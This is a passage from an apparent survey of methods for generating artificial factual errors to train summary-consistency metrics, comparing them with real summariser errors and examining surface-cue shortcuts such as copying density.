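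FactEdit gives BART the full article and creates errors by rejecting BART's best answers. In *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*, Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022) first trained BART on the opening five sentences of each article. They hid a subject, an object or the relation between them, and BART had to restore it from the rest of the article. They kept reference summaries out of this training so that BART would not memorise phrases from them.

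FactEdit then hides one phrase at a time in the reference summaries and has BART produce a ranked list of candidates to fill the gap. For "engineers found ___ in the roof", the first candidate might be "cracks", the second "large cracks" and the seventh "a gas leak". FactEdit uses candidates ranked 5 to 15, which are expected to be plausible but usually wrong. The researchers chose this range after reading 500 altered summaries. The method produced 1,233,329 inconsistent and 308,332 consistent examples for CNN/DM, and 724,304 inconsistent and 181,076 consistent examples for XSum. Like the 2020 work by Cao and colleagues, FactEdit was built to train a model that corrects summaries, but its data could equally be used to train a metric.

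Neither MFMA nor FactEdit lets the developer decide what kind of error to make. Falsesum does, at least in part. Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *Falsesum*, began by breaking both the article and a reference sentence into predicates (what happened) and arguments (who or what was involved, where and when). The predicates from the Harwick story include "vote", "close", "back" and "reopen", and the arguments include "Harwick council", "Maria Dent" and "Norbridge". The program shuffles them into two lists, so that nothing shows which argument belongs to which predicate. It then blanks out some of the phrases in the reference sentence:

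> ___ ___ its pool in March after engineers found cracks in the roof.

The language model T5 receives the lists, the sentence with blanks, and a code, either "intrinsic" or "extrinsic". In training, it always has to restore the original sentence. When the code is "intrinsic", the lists contain the missing phrases, "Harwick council" and "close", so T5 learns to pick from the lists. When the code is "extrinsic", the program removes those phrases from the lists, so T5 learns to write something that isn't listed.

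To generate errors, the program removes the correct phrases from the lists under both codes. With the intrinsic code, T5 still picks from the lists, but only wrong phrases remain, so it might write "Norbridge will reopen its pool in March after engineers found cracks in the roof." With the extrinsic code, it might write "The county will sell its pool in March after engineers found cracks in the roof." Utama and colleagues checked outputs manually and found that only 65% of the extrinsic ones had the intended type of error, probably because copying from the lists is easier than inventing something.

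The program also deletes one argument from every extracted statement, which makes it harder for T5 to rebuild a true one. During training, it strips adjectives and adverbs from 10% of the correct phrases, so that "recently elected prime minister" might become "minister". T5 then has to supply the missing description, so it learns to attach false ones later. The researchers ran the method on CNN/DM and used 100,000 of the resulting examples for training.

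### Editing the meaning, or taking a poor paraphrase

*AMRFACT* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives the developer more control over the error by editing a representation of the sentence's meaning. It uses Abstract Meaning Representation, which turns a sentence into a graph where each node is a concept and labelled links show the concepts' roles. In the graph of the first Harwick sentence, "close" is linked to "council" as the one who acts, "pool" as the thing acted on, and "March" as the time. An "after" node connects the closure to the engineers' discovery.

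A program edits the graph, and a language model turns it back into a sentence. The edits cover five types of error:

- **Predicate:** adding or removing a negation, or replacing a concept with its opposite, so that the council will "open" its pool.
- **Entity:** replacing a name or number with another from the article, or exchanging the one who acts and the one acted on.
- **Circumstance:** changing a time or place, or strengthening a possibility, so that the club's members "must" move to Norbridge.
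- **Discourse link:** reversing the order of events or cause and effect, so that the pool closes "before" engineers find cracks.
- **Out of article:** inserting a name, time or place that the article doesn't contain.

The model rewrites the whole sentence, so it can adjust the grammar to fit the edit. FactCC's rules can't do this because they replace words and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

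The method then filters the edited sentences. An entailment model checks whether each one still follows from the original, which would mean the edit changed nothing important. A second model, BARTScore, estimates how well the edited sentence fits the article. The method keeps only sentences with an entailment score below one threshold and a BARTScore above another.

The program produced 141,570 edited sentences from CNN/DM references. The finished set had 15,834 examples, half of them consistent, so fewer than 6% of the edited sentences ended up in it. Although the program controlled the type of error, the mix was uneven. About 36% of the errors were wrong predicates, 34% were wrong entities, and less than 4% involved discourse links.

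(*AMRFact* describes FactCC as altering reference summaries. FactCC's own paper is clear that it alters source sentences, and Cao and colleagues named this as the difference between their method and FactCC.)

The last method uses unintended errors in generated text. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, ran a paraphrasing model on reference summaries and used its tenth-best output as an inconsistent example. They assumed that a low-ranked paraphrase is more likely to contain an error than the best one. For the first Harwick sentence, the tenth-best paraphrase might be "Harwick council will shut its pool in March, when engineers will look for cracks in the roof." Because the mistake arises during text generation, it may resemble a summariser's mistakes more closely than a swapped name does. But the developer can't choose the type of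 error or be sure that there is one. Goyal and Durrett generated 40,000 training examples each for CNN/DM and XSum.

The methods leave very different amounts of the first Harwick sentence intact:

| Method | Possible inconsistent version | Origin of the new material |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues (2020) | Harwick council will close its pool in **June** after engineers found cracks in the roof. | Article |
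| DocNLI, word replacement | Harwick council will close its **doors** in **2019** after **police** found cracks in the **walls**. | BERT, without the article |
| MFMA | Harwick council will close its **library** in March after **inspectors** found **damp** in the roof. | BART, with part of the article |
| FactEdit | Harwick council will close its pool in March after engineers found **a gas leak** in the roof. | BART, with the full article |
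| Falsesum, intrinsic | **Norbridge** will **reopen** its pool in March after engineers found cracks in the roof. | Article |
| Falsesum, extrinsic | **The county** will **sell** its pool in March after engineers found cracks in the roof. | T5 |
| AMRFact, predicate | Harwick council will **open** its pool in March after engineers found cracks in the roof. | List of opposites |
| Tenth-best paraphrase | Harwick council will **shut** its pool in March, **when engineers will look for** cracks in the roof. | Paraphrasing model |

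### Consistent examples that copy the source

The starting text also determines what a metric learns to accept as consistent. FactCC's consistent examples are source sentences, either unchanged except for noise or translated into another language and back. In the Harwick example, every pair of adjacent words in the unchanged sentence also occurs in the article, while four of the 14 pairs in the back-translation are new. Real back-translations can change more, and one that Kryściński and colleagues print moves a whole clause to the front. But even that one restates a single sentence at about its original length, while a summary often condenses several.

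An XSum-style summary of the same story might be "Swimmers in Harwick face losing their pool because of a damaged roof." The article supports this summary but contains almost none of its word pairs. FactCC's training data include no examples like it labeled "consistent", so a metric that has learned to detect mismatched words may reject it.

Word overlap helps more on some datasets than on others. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a recent language model, still includes the XSum summaries labelled by Maynez and colleagues among its tests, and notes that word overlap is a weaker cue there than on summaries of CNN/DM articles.

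Starting from reference summaries reduces this problem because the consistent examples are then real summaries, which can draw on several source sentences. The inconsistent version often differs from the reference by only a phrase, so both overlap with the article about equally. How much rewording the training data contains still depends on the dataset, and CNN/DM's references copy a good deal from their articles.

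### References that nobody has checked

Methods that alter reference summaries normally assume that the unaltered reference is consistent, which is usually false for XSum. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, and Goyal and Durrett note that it is common in this line of work.

Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in roughly three quarters of XSum references, and most of these references added information from outside the article. Such extrinsic errors appeared in 73.1% of all references and intrinsic errors in 7.4%, with some references containing both. These counts are cautious because they include a reference only if all three annotators marked the same type of error on at least one word. An entailment model's ratings also support this finding, though less strongly, because the model was trained on pairs of single sentences. It rated 47.2% of the references as neither following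 from the article nor contradicting it, a larger share than for the summaries from any of the four summarisation models tested.

XSum's reference summaries contain facts missing from their sources because XSum uses an article's opening sentence as the summary and the rest as the source. Journalists often put facts in the opening sentence that they don't repeat later. Most of these additions are presumably true, which is why Maynez and colleagues didn't check the references for truth. Even intrinsic errors can be harmless. For example, "President Obama" counts as an intrinsic error if the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them.

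*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) includes a reference summary that reports Katie Archibald's omnium gold at the European track championships in Paris. The article, as printed in the paper, gives her surname and describes her win but doesn't mention Paris or the championships.

Suppose the reference summary for the Harwick story were instead "Swimmers in a northern town are to lose their Victorian pool." The article gives neither the region nor the age of the building. A developer who changes "pool" to "library" gets a correctly labelled inconsistent example. But the original summary goes into the training set labelled as consistent, which trains the metric to accept "northern" and "Victorian". Better methods of inserting errors can't fix this, because the wrong label is on the unaltered summary.

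CNN/DM's references are "generally much more reliable" than XSum's, according to Goyal and Durrett, though researchers first used them to build a question-answering dataset. Guo and colleagues scored the references of three datasets with three automatic metrics, and CNN/DM scored highest by a wide margin on all three. They attribute this to CNN/DM's low level of abstraction, so the metrics may partly reward copying. XL-Sum, a newer collection that uses the bold paragraphs of BBC articles as summaries, scored little better than XSum.

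The 76.9% figure applies to the XSum versions of FactEdit and the paraphrase data, but not to most of the methods described here, which used CNN/DM. If the rate in the sample of 500 holds for the whole collection, about 139,000 of FactEdit's 181,076 XSum examples labelled consistent contain something that the article doesn't support.

Faulty reference summaries can also serve as examples of inconsistency. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) presents a benchmark for testing language models. The researchers took references that had needed editing to become consistent and used the unedited versions as inconsistent summaries, so a program didn't have to generate these errors. They also generated summaries with MFMA, which hides and refills phrases. Because this doesn't guarantee an error, they labelled the results by hand and kept only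 the inconsistent ones.

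## Comparisons of artificial errors with the errors summarisers make

Researchers check whether artificial errors resemble real ones by sorting both by type and comparing the proportions. In 2021, Goyal and Durrett labelled the errors by hand in 100 XSum summaries from BART and 50 CNN/DM summaries from ten models. They also labelled samples of two kinds of artificial errors, one made with FactCC's rules and the other taken from low-ranked paraphrases.

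### Merged sentences and swapped pronouns

Goyal and Durrett used four categories of error. Entity errors concern names, quantities and dates. Event errors are false claims about what happened or who did it. Noun-phrase errors are mistakes in other descriptions, such as a wrong adjective. The fourth category covers garbled or repeated text. Goyal and Durrett divided the first three categories into intrinsic errors, which misuse material from the article, and extrinsic errors, which add material that isn't in it. In one example, an article quotes Apple's lawyer Paul Anastassiou on a phone network run by Telstra. "Paul Telstra" would be an intrinsic entity error, and a press conference that the article never mentions would be an extrinsic event error.

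Summarisation models made very different errors on the two datasets. On XSum, 60% of BART's errors were extrinsic. Goyal and Durrett attribute this partly to the reference summaries, since a model trained on references with outside facts learns to add such facts. The other 40% were intrinsic and arose largely from BART wrongly combining information from distant parts of the article.

On CNN/DM, only 14% of summaries contained an error. Most errors were intrinsic, concerned events, and arose when a model compressed a sentence or merged two. One summary described two boys from Delaware as in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in hospital after a trip there.

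FactCC's rules rarely produce errors like this. When the artificial errors did misstate an event using information from the source, almost all were pronoun swaps, such as "her new iPhone" for Apple's new iPhone. Goyal and Durrett concluded that the artificial data did not reflect the errors of real summarisers. They added that data modelled on one dataset's errors would probably not suit the other. The metrics they trained on artificial errors did much worse on real summaries.

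The exact percentages are uncertain. If 14% of the 50 CNN/DM summaries were faulty, the breakdown for that dataset rests on about seven summaries. The two researchers both labelled another set of 50 summaries. They agreed on what counted as an error 74% of the time, and when they marked the same words, they agreed on the category 84% of the time, so they fully agreed on only about 62% of errors. A split of 60% to 40% could easily shift with other annotators, but the finding about pronoun swaps is too lopsided for different annotators to change it much.

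### FRANK's seven types

FRANK offers a finer classification and many more summaries. Pagnoni and colleagues had crowd workers label 250 summaries from each of five models on CNN/DM and four on XSum. Their typology has seven types, shown here with invented errors about the closure of the Harwick pool:

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | Harwick council voted to repair the swimming pool. |
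| Entity | Who or what is involved | Engineers voted to close the swimming pool. |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or certainty | The pool will close in June. |
| Coreference | A pronoun or similar word points to the wrong thing, or to nothing | Harwick council will close its pool. Its 310 members may move to Norbridge. |
| Discourse link | The order of statements or the causal link between them | Engineers found cracks in the roof after the council voted to close the pool. |
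| Out of article | The article doesn't contain the information | The pool opened in 1936. |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to have a clear meaning | The pool close have found the roof. |

In the article, "its 310 members" refers to the swimming club. The summary leaves the club out, so the members seem to belong to the council.

The next table gives the share of each model's summaries that were faulty, and the share of those faulty summaries that contained each type of error. A summary can contain several types, so the error-type shares can add up to more than 100%.

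| Model | Faulty | Predicate | Entity | Circumstance | Coreference | Link | Out of article | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN/DM** | | | | | | | | |
| Seq2Seq | 74.8% | 11% | 46% | 13% | 15% | 5% | 14% | 24% |
| Pointer-generator | 26.5% | 4% | 46% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| Bottom-Up | 62.6% | 6% | 56% | 6% | 17% | 9% | 6% | 21% |
| BERTSum | 27.2% | 10% | 37% | 10% | 23% | 3% | 13% | 10% |
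| BART | 23.8% | 4% | 25% | 8% | 33% | 4% | 17% | 17% |
| **XSum** | | | | | | | | |
| Pointer-generator | 96.9% | 16% | 28% | 11% | 1% | 1% | 34% | 13% |
| TConvS2S | 89.8% | 10% | 24% | 18% | 1% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| TranS2S | 96.9% | 10% | 32% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 1% |
| BERTS2S | 83.7% | 10% | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |

(The main text of FRANK's paper gives the overall rates for BERTSum and BART the other way round. The figures here come from its detailed breakdown.)

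Out-of-article errors are the most common type for every XSum model. Coreference and link errors are rare because each XSum summary is a single sentence.

On CNN/DM, the mix of errors changed as models improved. Multiplying the columns shows that 34% of all Seq2Seq summaries contained an entity error, the kind that swapping names imitates, compared with 6% for BART, the strongest of the five models. Coreference errors fell much less, from 11% to 8%, and became BART's most common type. However, BART had only about 60 faulty summaries, so its 33% is about 20 summaries and its 4% is two or three.

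Pagnoni and colleagues also tested which errors each metric detects. They measured how well a metric's scores correlated with human judgements, then left out one family of errors and measured again. If the correlation dropped, the metric had been detecting that family. FactCC detected predicate, entity and circumstance errors better than the other metrics did, but its scores were almost unrelated to coreference and link errors.

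FactCC does train on swapped pronouns, which Pagnoni and colleagues count as coreference errors, but a swapped pronoun usually clashes with a name in its own sentence, as in "Councillor Maria Dent said he had backed the closure". In the Harwick summary above, "its" is the right word and comes straight from the article, so the error shows only when someone works out what "its" refers to in each text. Pagnoni and colleagues concluded that artificial errors must go beyond simple pronoun swaps for metrics to learn to detect this family of errors.

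### Errors made by leaving text out

In 2024, Luo and colleagues argued that coreference and link errors are hard to make artificially. In one of their examples, the president of Barcelona football club says in an article that the club's leaders are very happy with the coach, Luis Enrique. The summary leaves out the coach's name, so the leaders seem to be very happy with the president. In another, an article reports goldfish of up to 2 kg and koi carp of up to 8 kg, but the summary reports goldfish of up to 8 kg.

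The summaries in their examples are largely strings of words copied from the source and joined together. The same thing could happen with the Harwick story:

> Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool, which reopened in June.

Both halves of the claim are in the article, but it was the Norbridge pool that reopened in June. Luo and colleagues class this kind of merging as a discourse-link error, though FRANK's definition of that category focuses on wrong time order and wrong causal links. Goyal and Durrett would probably call the merging an intrinsic event error.

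Because FactCC's rules work within single sentences, they never remove the sentence that a pronoun depends on. MFMA's refilled phrases change who or what a statement is about but mostly keep the summary's structure. Both methods create errors through the words they insert, whereas in the copied summaries every word comes from the source and the error is in how the words fit together.

Word swaps can sometimes produce the same false claim as a summariser, in a different form. For example, replacing "Norbridge" with "Harwick" in the article's last sentence also produces the claim that a Harwick pool reopened in June. But a name swap can't create a false causal link between two true statements or leave a correct pronoun without its referent.

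AMRFact's artificial errors are closer to those summarisers make. Qiu and colleagues criticised earlier artificial data for covering too few types of error, and their own data include link errors, but only a few. Luo and colleagues accept that developers could keep adding rules, or use language models, whenever they find a type of error that metrics miss. They doubt that this would scale, because it takes repeated manual work and some errors are hard to define.

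To measure the consequences, they ran two metrics, MFMA and SummaC-Conv, on FRANK's test set and counted how many faulty summaries of each type the metrics accepted as consistent. SummaC-Conv is the trained version of Laban and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence method.

| Type of error | Missed by MFMA | Missed by SummaC-Conv |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Discourse link | 66.7% | 57.1% |
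| Grammar | 30.6% | 31.6% |
| Predicate | 21.9% | 18.1% |
| Entity | 20.6% | 23.4% |
| Circumstance | 20.0% | 15.5% |
| Out of article | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| Other | 87.5% | 75.0% |

Luo and colleagues found that both metrics did worse than guessing on coreference and link errors. They don't report the number of cases, but the smallest numbers that fit all their percentages are 81 coreference errors and 21 link errors. FRANK's error rates for the five CNN/DM models predict roughly the same totals. If these counts are right, each metric missed 55 of the 81 coreference errors (95% confidence interval for the miss rate about 57% to 77%), and MFMA missed 14 of the 21 link errors (about 45% to 83%). MFMA's true miss rate on link errors could therefore be no worse than guessing, and the two metrics' results on these errors differ by two summaries.

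The comparison between error types is also partly a comparison between datasets. Nearly all the coreference and link errors are in CNN/DM summaries, while most out-of-article errors are in XSum summaries. Only about 5% of the XSum summaries in the test set are consistent, so a metric that rejects almost any heavily reworded summary will miss few errors there, whatever their type. It is fairer to compare coreference errors with grammar errors, most of which are also in CNN/DM summaries. Both metrics missed about 31% of the grammar errors, less than half their miss rate for coreference errors.

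### Whether these errors are hard for every method

MFMA may miss coreference and link errors because its training data lack them. A simpler explanation is that these errors are hard to detect however a metric is trained. SummaC-Conv could help to separate the two explanations, because most of it is an entailment model trained on sentence pairs written by people.

This is not a clean test, though. Laban and colleagues trained the metric's final layer on 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples, but that layer has only 50 weights, which turn the spread of entailment scores for a summary sentence into a single number. It doesn't process words, so the artificial examples can hardly have taught it to overlook a pronoun.

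A more likely cause is that SummaC-Conv compares one summary sentence with one source sentence at a time. "Its 310 members may move to Norbridge" closely matches a sentence in the Harwick article, so it would probably get a high score. The mistake depends on the previous summary sentence, which the entailment model doesn't receive.

Metrics of other designs have also had trouble with coreference and link errors. FRANK tested two metrics that generate questions from the summary and compare the answers from the summary and the source, and their scores were negatively correlated with these errors. Guo and colleagues tested three metrics on FRANK, including BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in two texts, and all three generally did worst on these errors. The best metric for them in FRANK's own comparison was DAE, which checks grammatical relations between pairs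 of words and whose artificial training data came from low-ranked paraphrases. Artificial data can evidently help with these errors to some extent.

Summaries that only copy text from the source provide a more direct test, since they contain no wrong names or numbers that could affect a metric's score. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, collected 1,600 such summaries of CNN/DM articles from 16 systems. Four trained annotators found that 3.9% contained a pronoun or similar word that referred to the wrong thing, and 1.1% contained a false link between statements. Another 15.4% had a word with no clear referent, and 10.7% had a broken link, such as an opening "But" with nothing before it. Strictly speaking, the source still supports the summaries in these last two groups, but they can mislead a reader.

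FactCC, DAE, BERTScore and the question-based metric QuestEval all had correlations between −0.04 and 0.09 with wrong references. Training on artificial errors can't fully explain these low correlations, because BERTScore and QuestEval don't depend on such errors. FactCC did better on false links, with a correlation of 0.24, the highest of any metric tested, but only 18 summaries had false links.

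Zhang and colleagues then built a check for wrong references. A program groups the words that refer to the same thing, separately in the source and in the summary, and the check looks for words that have changed groups. It flagged 32 summaries, 28 of them correctly, but found fewer than half of the cases that the annotators had marked.

The detector that Luo and colleagues trained on human-labelled real summaries still missed 51.9% of coreference errors and 47.6% of link errors, though MFMA and SummaC-Conv missed more of both. Artificial data lacks some error types, which probably explains some of MFMA's misses, but much of the difficulty seems to be that these errors are inherently hard to detect.

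Human annotators also overlook coreference errors. When two of FRANK's annotators marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third had marked "no error" in 69.7% of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that someone who has just read the article fills in the missing name without noticing. FRANK's counts of coreference errors may therefore be too low.

### Disagreements between labelling schemes

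Researchers disagree about how common these errors are. *FRSUM* (2022) uses FRANK's typology but merges coreference, link and grammar errors into "other" because they seldom appear in generated summaries. Tang and colleagues also considered them uncommon and gave them no separate category when they compared error types across the datasets in AggreFact. They counted FRANK's coreference errors as noun-phrase errors and its link errors as predicate errors. Yet by FRANK's count, a third of BART's faulty CNN/DM summaries contained a coreference error. The definition greatly affects the count. FRANK treats pronouns with no clear referent as coreference errors, and in the copied summaries that Zhang and colleagues studied, these were four times as common as pronouns with the wrong referent.

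Tang and colleagues translated the labels of four datasets into a common scheme, which separates intrinsic from extrinsic errors and errors in noun phrases from errors in predicates. The proportions of error types still differed between datasets. For BART on XSum, Goyal and Durrett recorded more intrinsic errors, while the annotators of another dataset, CLIFF, recorded more extrinsic errors in noun phrases, though the two groups labelled different summaries. FRANK and XSumFaith, the dataset of Maynez and colleagues, contain labels for the same XSum summaries, but their proportions also looked dramatically different.

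Some of this may come from the translation. Tang and colleagues checked 30 faulty summaries from each of three datasets and judged over 90% of the translations correct, but they found FRANK the hardest to fit. They counted all its entity errors as extrinsic, although they noticed that such errors can also be intrinsic. "Engineers voted to close the swimming pool" would therefore count as extrinsic, even though the engineers are in the article. This probably helps explain why they classed about half of all CNN/DM errors as extrinsic, whereas Goyal and Durrett had found such errors rare on that dataset. In other cases, Tang and colleagues disagreed with the original annotators about whether an error was intrinsic or extrinsic.

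A gap between artificial and real errors means little if a different group labelled each kind. Goyal and Durrett avoided this problem by labelling both kinds themselves under one scheme. Luo and colleagues didn't label any artificial errors. They reasoned from how the methods work, so their study shows which errors metrics miss but doesn't measure how rare those errors are in the training data.

Error classification schemes still vary. In *Mycelium*, a review of benchmarks for unsupported statements in generated text, Belikova and Rykov (2026) found that categories with similar names overlap but don't match one to one. They warn that good results on synthetic errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones. The instructions in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* list only four types: out-of-article, entity, relation and whole-sentence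 errors. An annotator who notices a misleading "its" has to choose one of these, so the final counts won't show that it was a coreference error.

The detailed counts of errors by type come from models that are now several generations old. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five recent language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four automatic fact-checking methods gave the human summaries higher average scores, and the models were weakest on claims that required reasoning or combining information. Errors of that kind include wrongly merged statements but not swapped names. However, the study checked claims against outside knowledge instead of the source alone, so it measured truth more than factual consistency.

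## Tests of the artificial data: surface clues and wrong labels

Researchers can test artificial training data directly, before they measure how well a metric trained on it works. One test is to give a classifier only the summaries, without their sources. A summary's consistency depends on its source, so the classifier should do little better than guessing. If it does much better, the wording of the summaries reveals their labels, and a metric can learn those clues instead of learning to compare a summary with its source.

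### Guessing the label without the source

Researchers call this a hypothesis-only test, because "hypothesis" is the entailment term for the text being checked for support. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) applied it to hypotheses written by crowd workers. Given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker who needed a contradiction wrote that she is "not taking money" for them. Workers often used negation as a shortcut like this, and a simple classifier can learn the pattern. On SNLI, the best-known dataset of this kind, Poliak and colleagues reached 69% accuracy in 2018 without using the premise. Always choosing the most common of the three labels gives about 34%, according to *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019).

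Utama and colleagues ran the test on three sets of artificial errors, with two labels each:

| Classifier, given only the summary | FactCC | DocNLI | Falsesum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 50.8% | 53.6% | 50.0% |
| Average of word vectors, ignoring order | 60.4% | 70.4% | 56.1% |
| BiLSTM, a small network that processes words in order | 68.3% | 73.0% | 57.6% |
| RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model | 82.2% | 78.5% | 69.4% |

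RoBERTa did as well on FactCC as a classifier that is given the correct label for 64% of the examples and guesses the rest. The equivalent figures are 54% for DocNLI and 39% for Falsesum, whose developers tried to make true and false summaries alike in style, length and vocabulary.

The clues seem to differ between datasets. On FactCC, the word-vector classifier scored only about 10 points higher than always guessing the most common label, and RoBERTa added another 22, so most of the clues probably lie in how the words fit together. For example, "Councillor Maria Dent said he had backed the closure" consists of ordinary words, but the pronoun clashes with the name. On DocNLI, word vectors alone gained 17 points and RoBERTa added only 8, so the clues there may be the replacement words themselves.

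Yin and colleagues had tried to counter such clues in DocNLI by adding the pairs in which an altered summary serves as the source, but RoBERTa's 78.5% suggests that many clues remained. The added pairs also introduce a new clue for a model that receives both texts. DocNLI's altered summaries are inconsistent and its real ones consistent when the source is a full article, but these labels are reversed when the source is a short altered summary. A model could therefore predict the label from the length of the source and whether the summary looks altered, without comparing their contents. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) raises a similar concern about fact-checking data, where the way developers construct the evidence can teach models shortcuts.

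### When a clue is fair

A high score on this test doesn't prove that the data are bad, because real errors can also be spotted without the article. FRANK found garbled grammar in 24% of the faulty CNN/DM summaries from its oldest model. A metric may reasonably treat such signs as evidence of an error. They do harm when they are common in artificial errors but rare in real ones, as with FactCC's "coach Bordeaux".

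Training a summary-only classifier on artificial errors and running it on real ones can test whether the same surface clues appear in both. Proebsting and Poliak (2024) ran a similar test on entailment data in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*. They gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received, then trained a hypothesis-only classifier on each model's output. The classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on new examples from the same model, but only 51% to 65% on the human-written examples. Guessing gives about 33%, so some of the clues carried over, but many were specific to the model that wrote the examples. For example, the phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total.

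Even a clue that carries over to real summaries, such as plausibility, has limited value. A metric that relies on it may miss the error in "Harwick council will close its pool in June", because "June" is as plausible as the correct "March". Readers need the most help with errors like this because they can't notice them unaided. News is also often surprising, so the metric may reject an accurate summary of an unlikely event.

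### Copied wording as a clue

A model that does receive the source can still take a shortcut by checking how much of the summary is copied. Two measures describe this. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that belong to fragments copied from the source. Density is the average length of the fragment that each word belongs to, with zero for words that aren't copied. For a summary of n words with copied fragments of lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on:

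coverage = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + …) / n

density = (ℓ₁² + ℓ₂² + …) / n

The lengths are squared because each of the ℓ words in a fragment adds ℓ to the average. The first sentence of the Harwick reference summary has 15 words. If we ignore punctuation, its copied fragments are "Harwick council", "close", "its" and the ten words from "pool" to "roof". These fragments contain 14 words, so coverage is 14/15, or 0.93, and density is (4 + 1 + 1 + 100)/15, or 7.1.

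| Summary of the Harwick story | Consistent? | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harwick council will close its pool in March after engineers found cracks in the roof. | Yes | 0.93 | 7.1 |
| Harwick council will close its pool in June after engineers found cracks in the roof. | No | 0.93 | 4.0 |
| Swimmers in Harwick face losing their pool because of a damaged roof. | Yes | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool, which reopened in June. | No | 1.00 | 9.1 |

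A metric that treats a break in the copied text as a sign of error could label the first two sentences correctly. But it would reject the third, which is consistent, and accept the fourth, which joins two copied fragments into a false claim.

Utama and colleagues found the second kind of mistake on real summaries. They trained two copies of RoBERTa on the same entailment data, adding 100,000 FactCC examples for one and 100,000 Falsesum examples for the other. They divided FactCC's human-labelled test summaries into five groups by overlap, defined as coverage times density, with density rescaled to between 0 and 1. (Their paper swaps the names of the two measures.) In the group with a median overlap of 0.9, the FactCC model called nearly everything consistent, and its balanced accuracy fell close to 50%. The Falsesum model did better in every group, and its lead was largest in this one. The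 shared entailment data can't explain the difference.

*TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) compares how much the summaries in five training sets copy from their source documents, using 5,000 examples from each set. The paper's own dataset contains real model summaries labeled by a large language model, and the other four contain artificial errors.

| Training set | Coverage | Density | Coverage × density |
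|---|---|---|---|
| TrueTeacher | 0.86 | 2.41 | 2.15 |
| FactEdit | 0.86 | 2.92 | 2.67 |
| Falsesum | 0.88 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| FactCC | 0.93 | 8.16 | 7.93 |
| DocNLI | 0.85 | 15.66 | 15.20 |

(The last column averages the products for individual summaries, so it differs slightly from the product of the averages.)

Coverage hardly varies, so the datasets differ mainly in the length of the copied fragments. FactCC's fragments are long because it starts from source sentences. DocNLI's are also long, which is more surprising because it starts from reference summaries. If the sample included the added pairs, they may explain this, because in most of them the source repeats the whole summary and adds one sentence. Falsesum and FactEdit, which use a model to refill phrases, copy only slightly more than the real summaries. But these averages mix consistent and inconsistent examples, so they don't show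 how well copying predicts the label within each dataset.

### Metrics that follow copying

In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) tested whether finished metrics' scores track how much a summary copies from its source. They call a feature a spurious correlate if it correlates with human judgements on the usual test data but not on a carefully constructed test set. Density, a measure of copying, is a candidate because summaries that copy more tend to be more faithful, but it can't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much.

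In a study of CNN/DM summaries from 16 systems, FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings and 0.59 with density. DAE, which checks grammatical relations, had correlations of 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC.

A good metric would also correlate somewhat with density, since faithful summaries tend to copy more. But if faithfulness were the only link between FactCC's scores and density, their correlation should be roughly 0.36 × 0.38, or 0.14. Noise in the human ratings could raise this estimate, though hardly to 0.59.

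These problems affect how well a metric ranks systems. Durmus and colleagues counted how often each metric picked the more faithful of two systems, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then repeated the count for systems that copied little and still had high human ratings, a group that included the best abstractive models of the time.

| Ranking by | All pairs of systems | Abstractive, faithful systems only |
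|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC's data, newer language model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Both metrics did worse than guessing among the abstractive, faithful systems. This group is a subset of 16 systems and yields few pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

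The last two rows use the same artificial errors and the same language model, Electra. For the last row, the researchers added a second task, predicting a summary's density from the model's internal representation, and reversed its training signal. This trained Electra to form a representation that helped detect errors but revealed little about density. The correlation with density fell to 0.28, and accuracy within the difficult group rose by more than 30 points. FactCC's data evidently contain useful information about consistency that Electra had not learned to use in ordinary training, when it relied on the amount of copying instead.

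Metrics trained on other kinds of data have similar weaknesses. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small classifier on human labels, using only surface features such as shared word pairs, shared names and relative length. They called a summary hard if the classifier was confidently wrong about it. All six metrics they tested, including MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini, did worse on hard summaries than on easy ones. Part of the drop may come from errors in the human labels, because a mislabeled summary is likely to end up among the hard ones.

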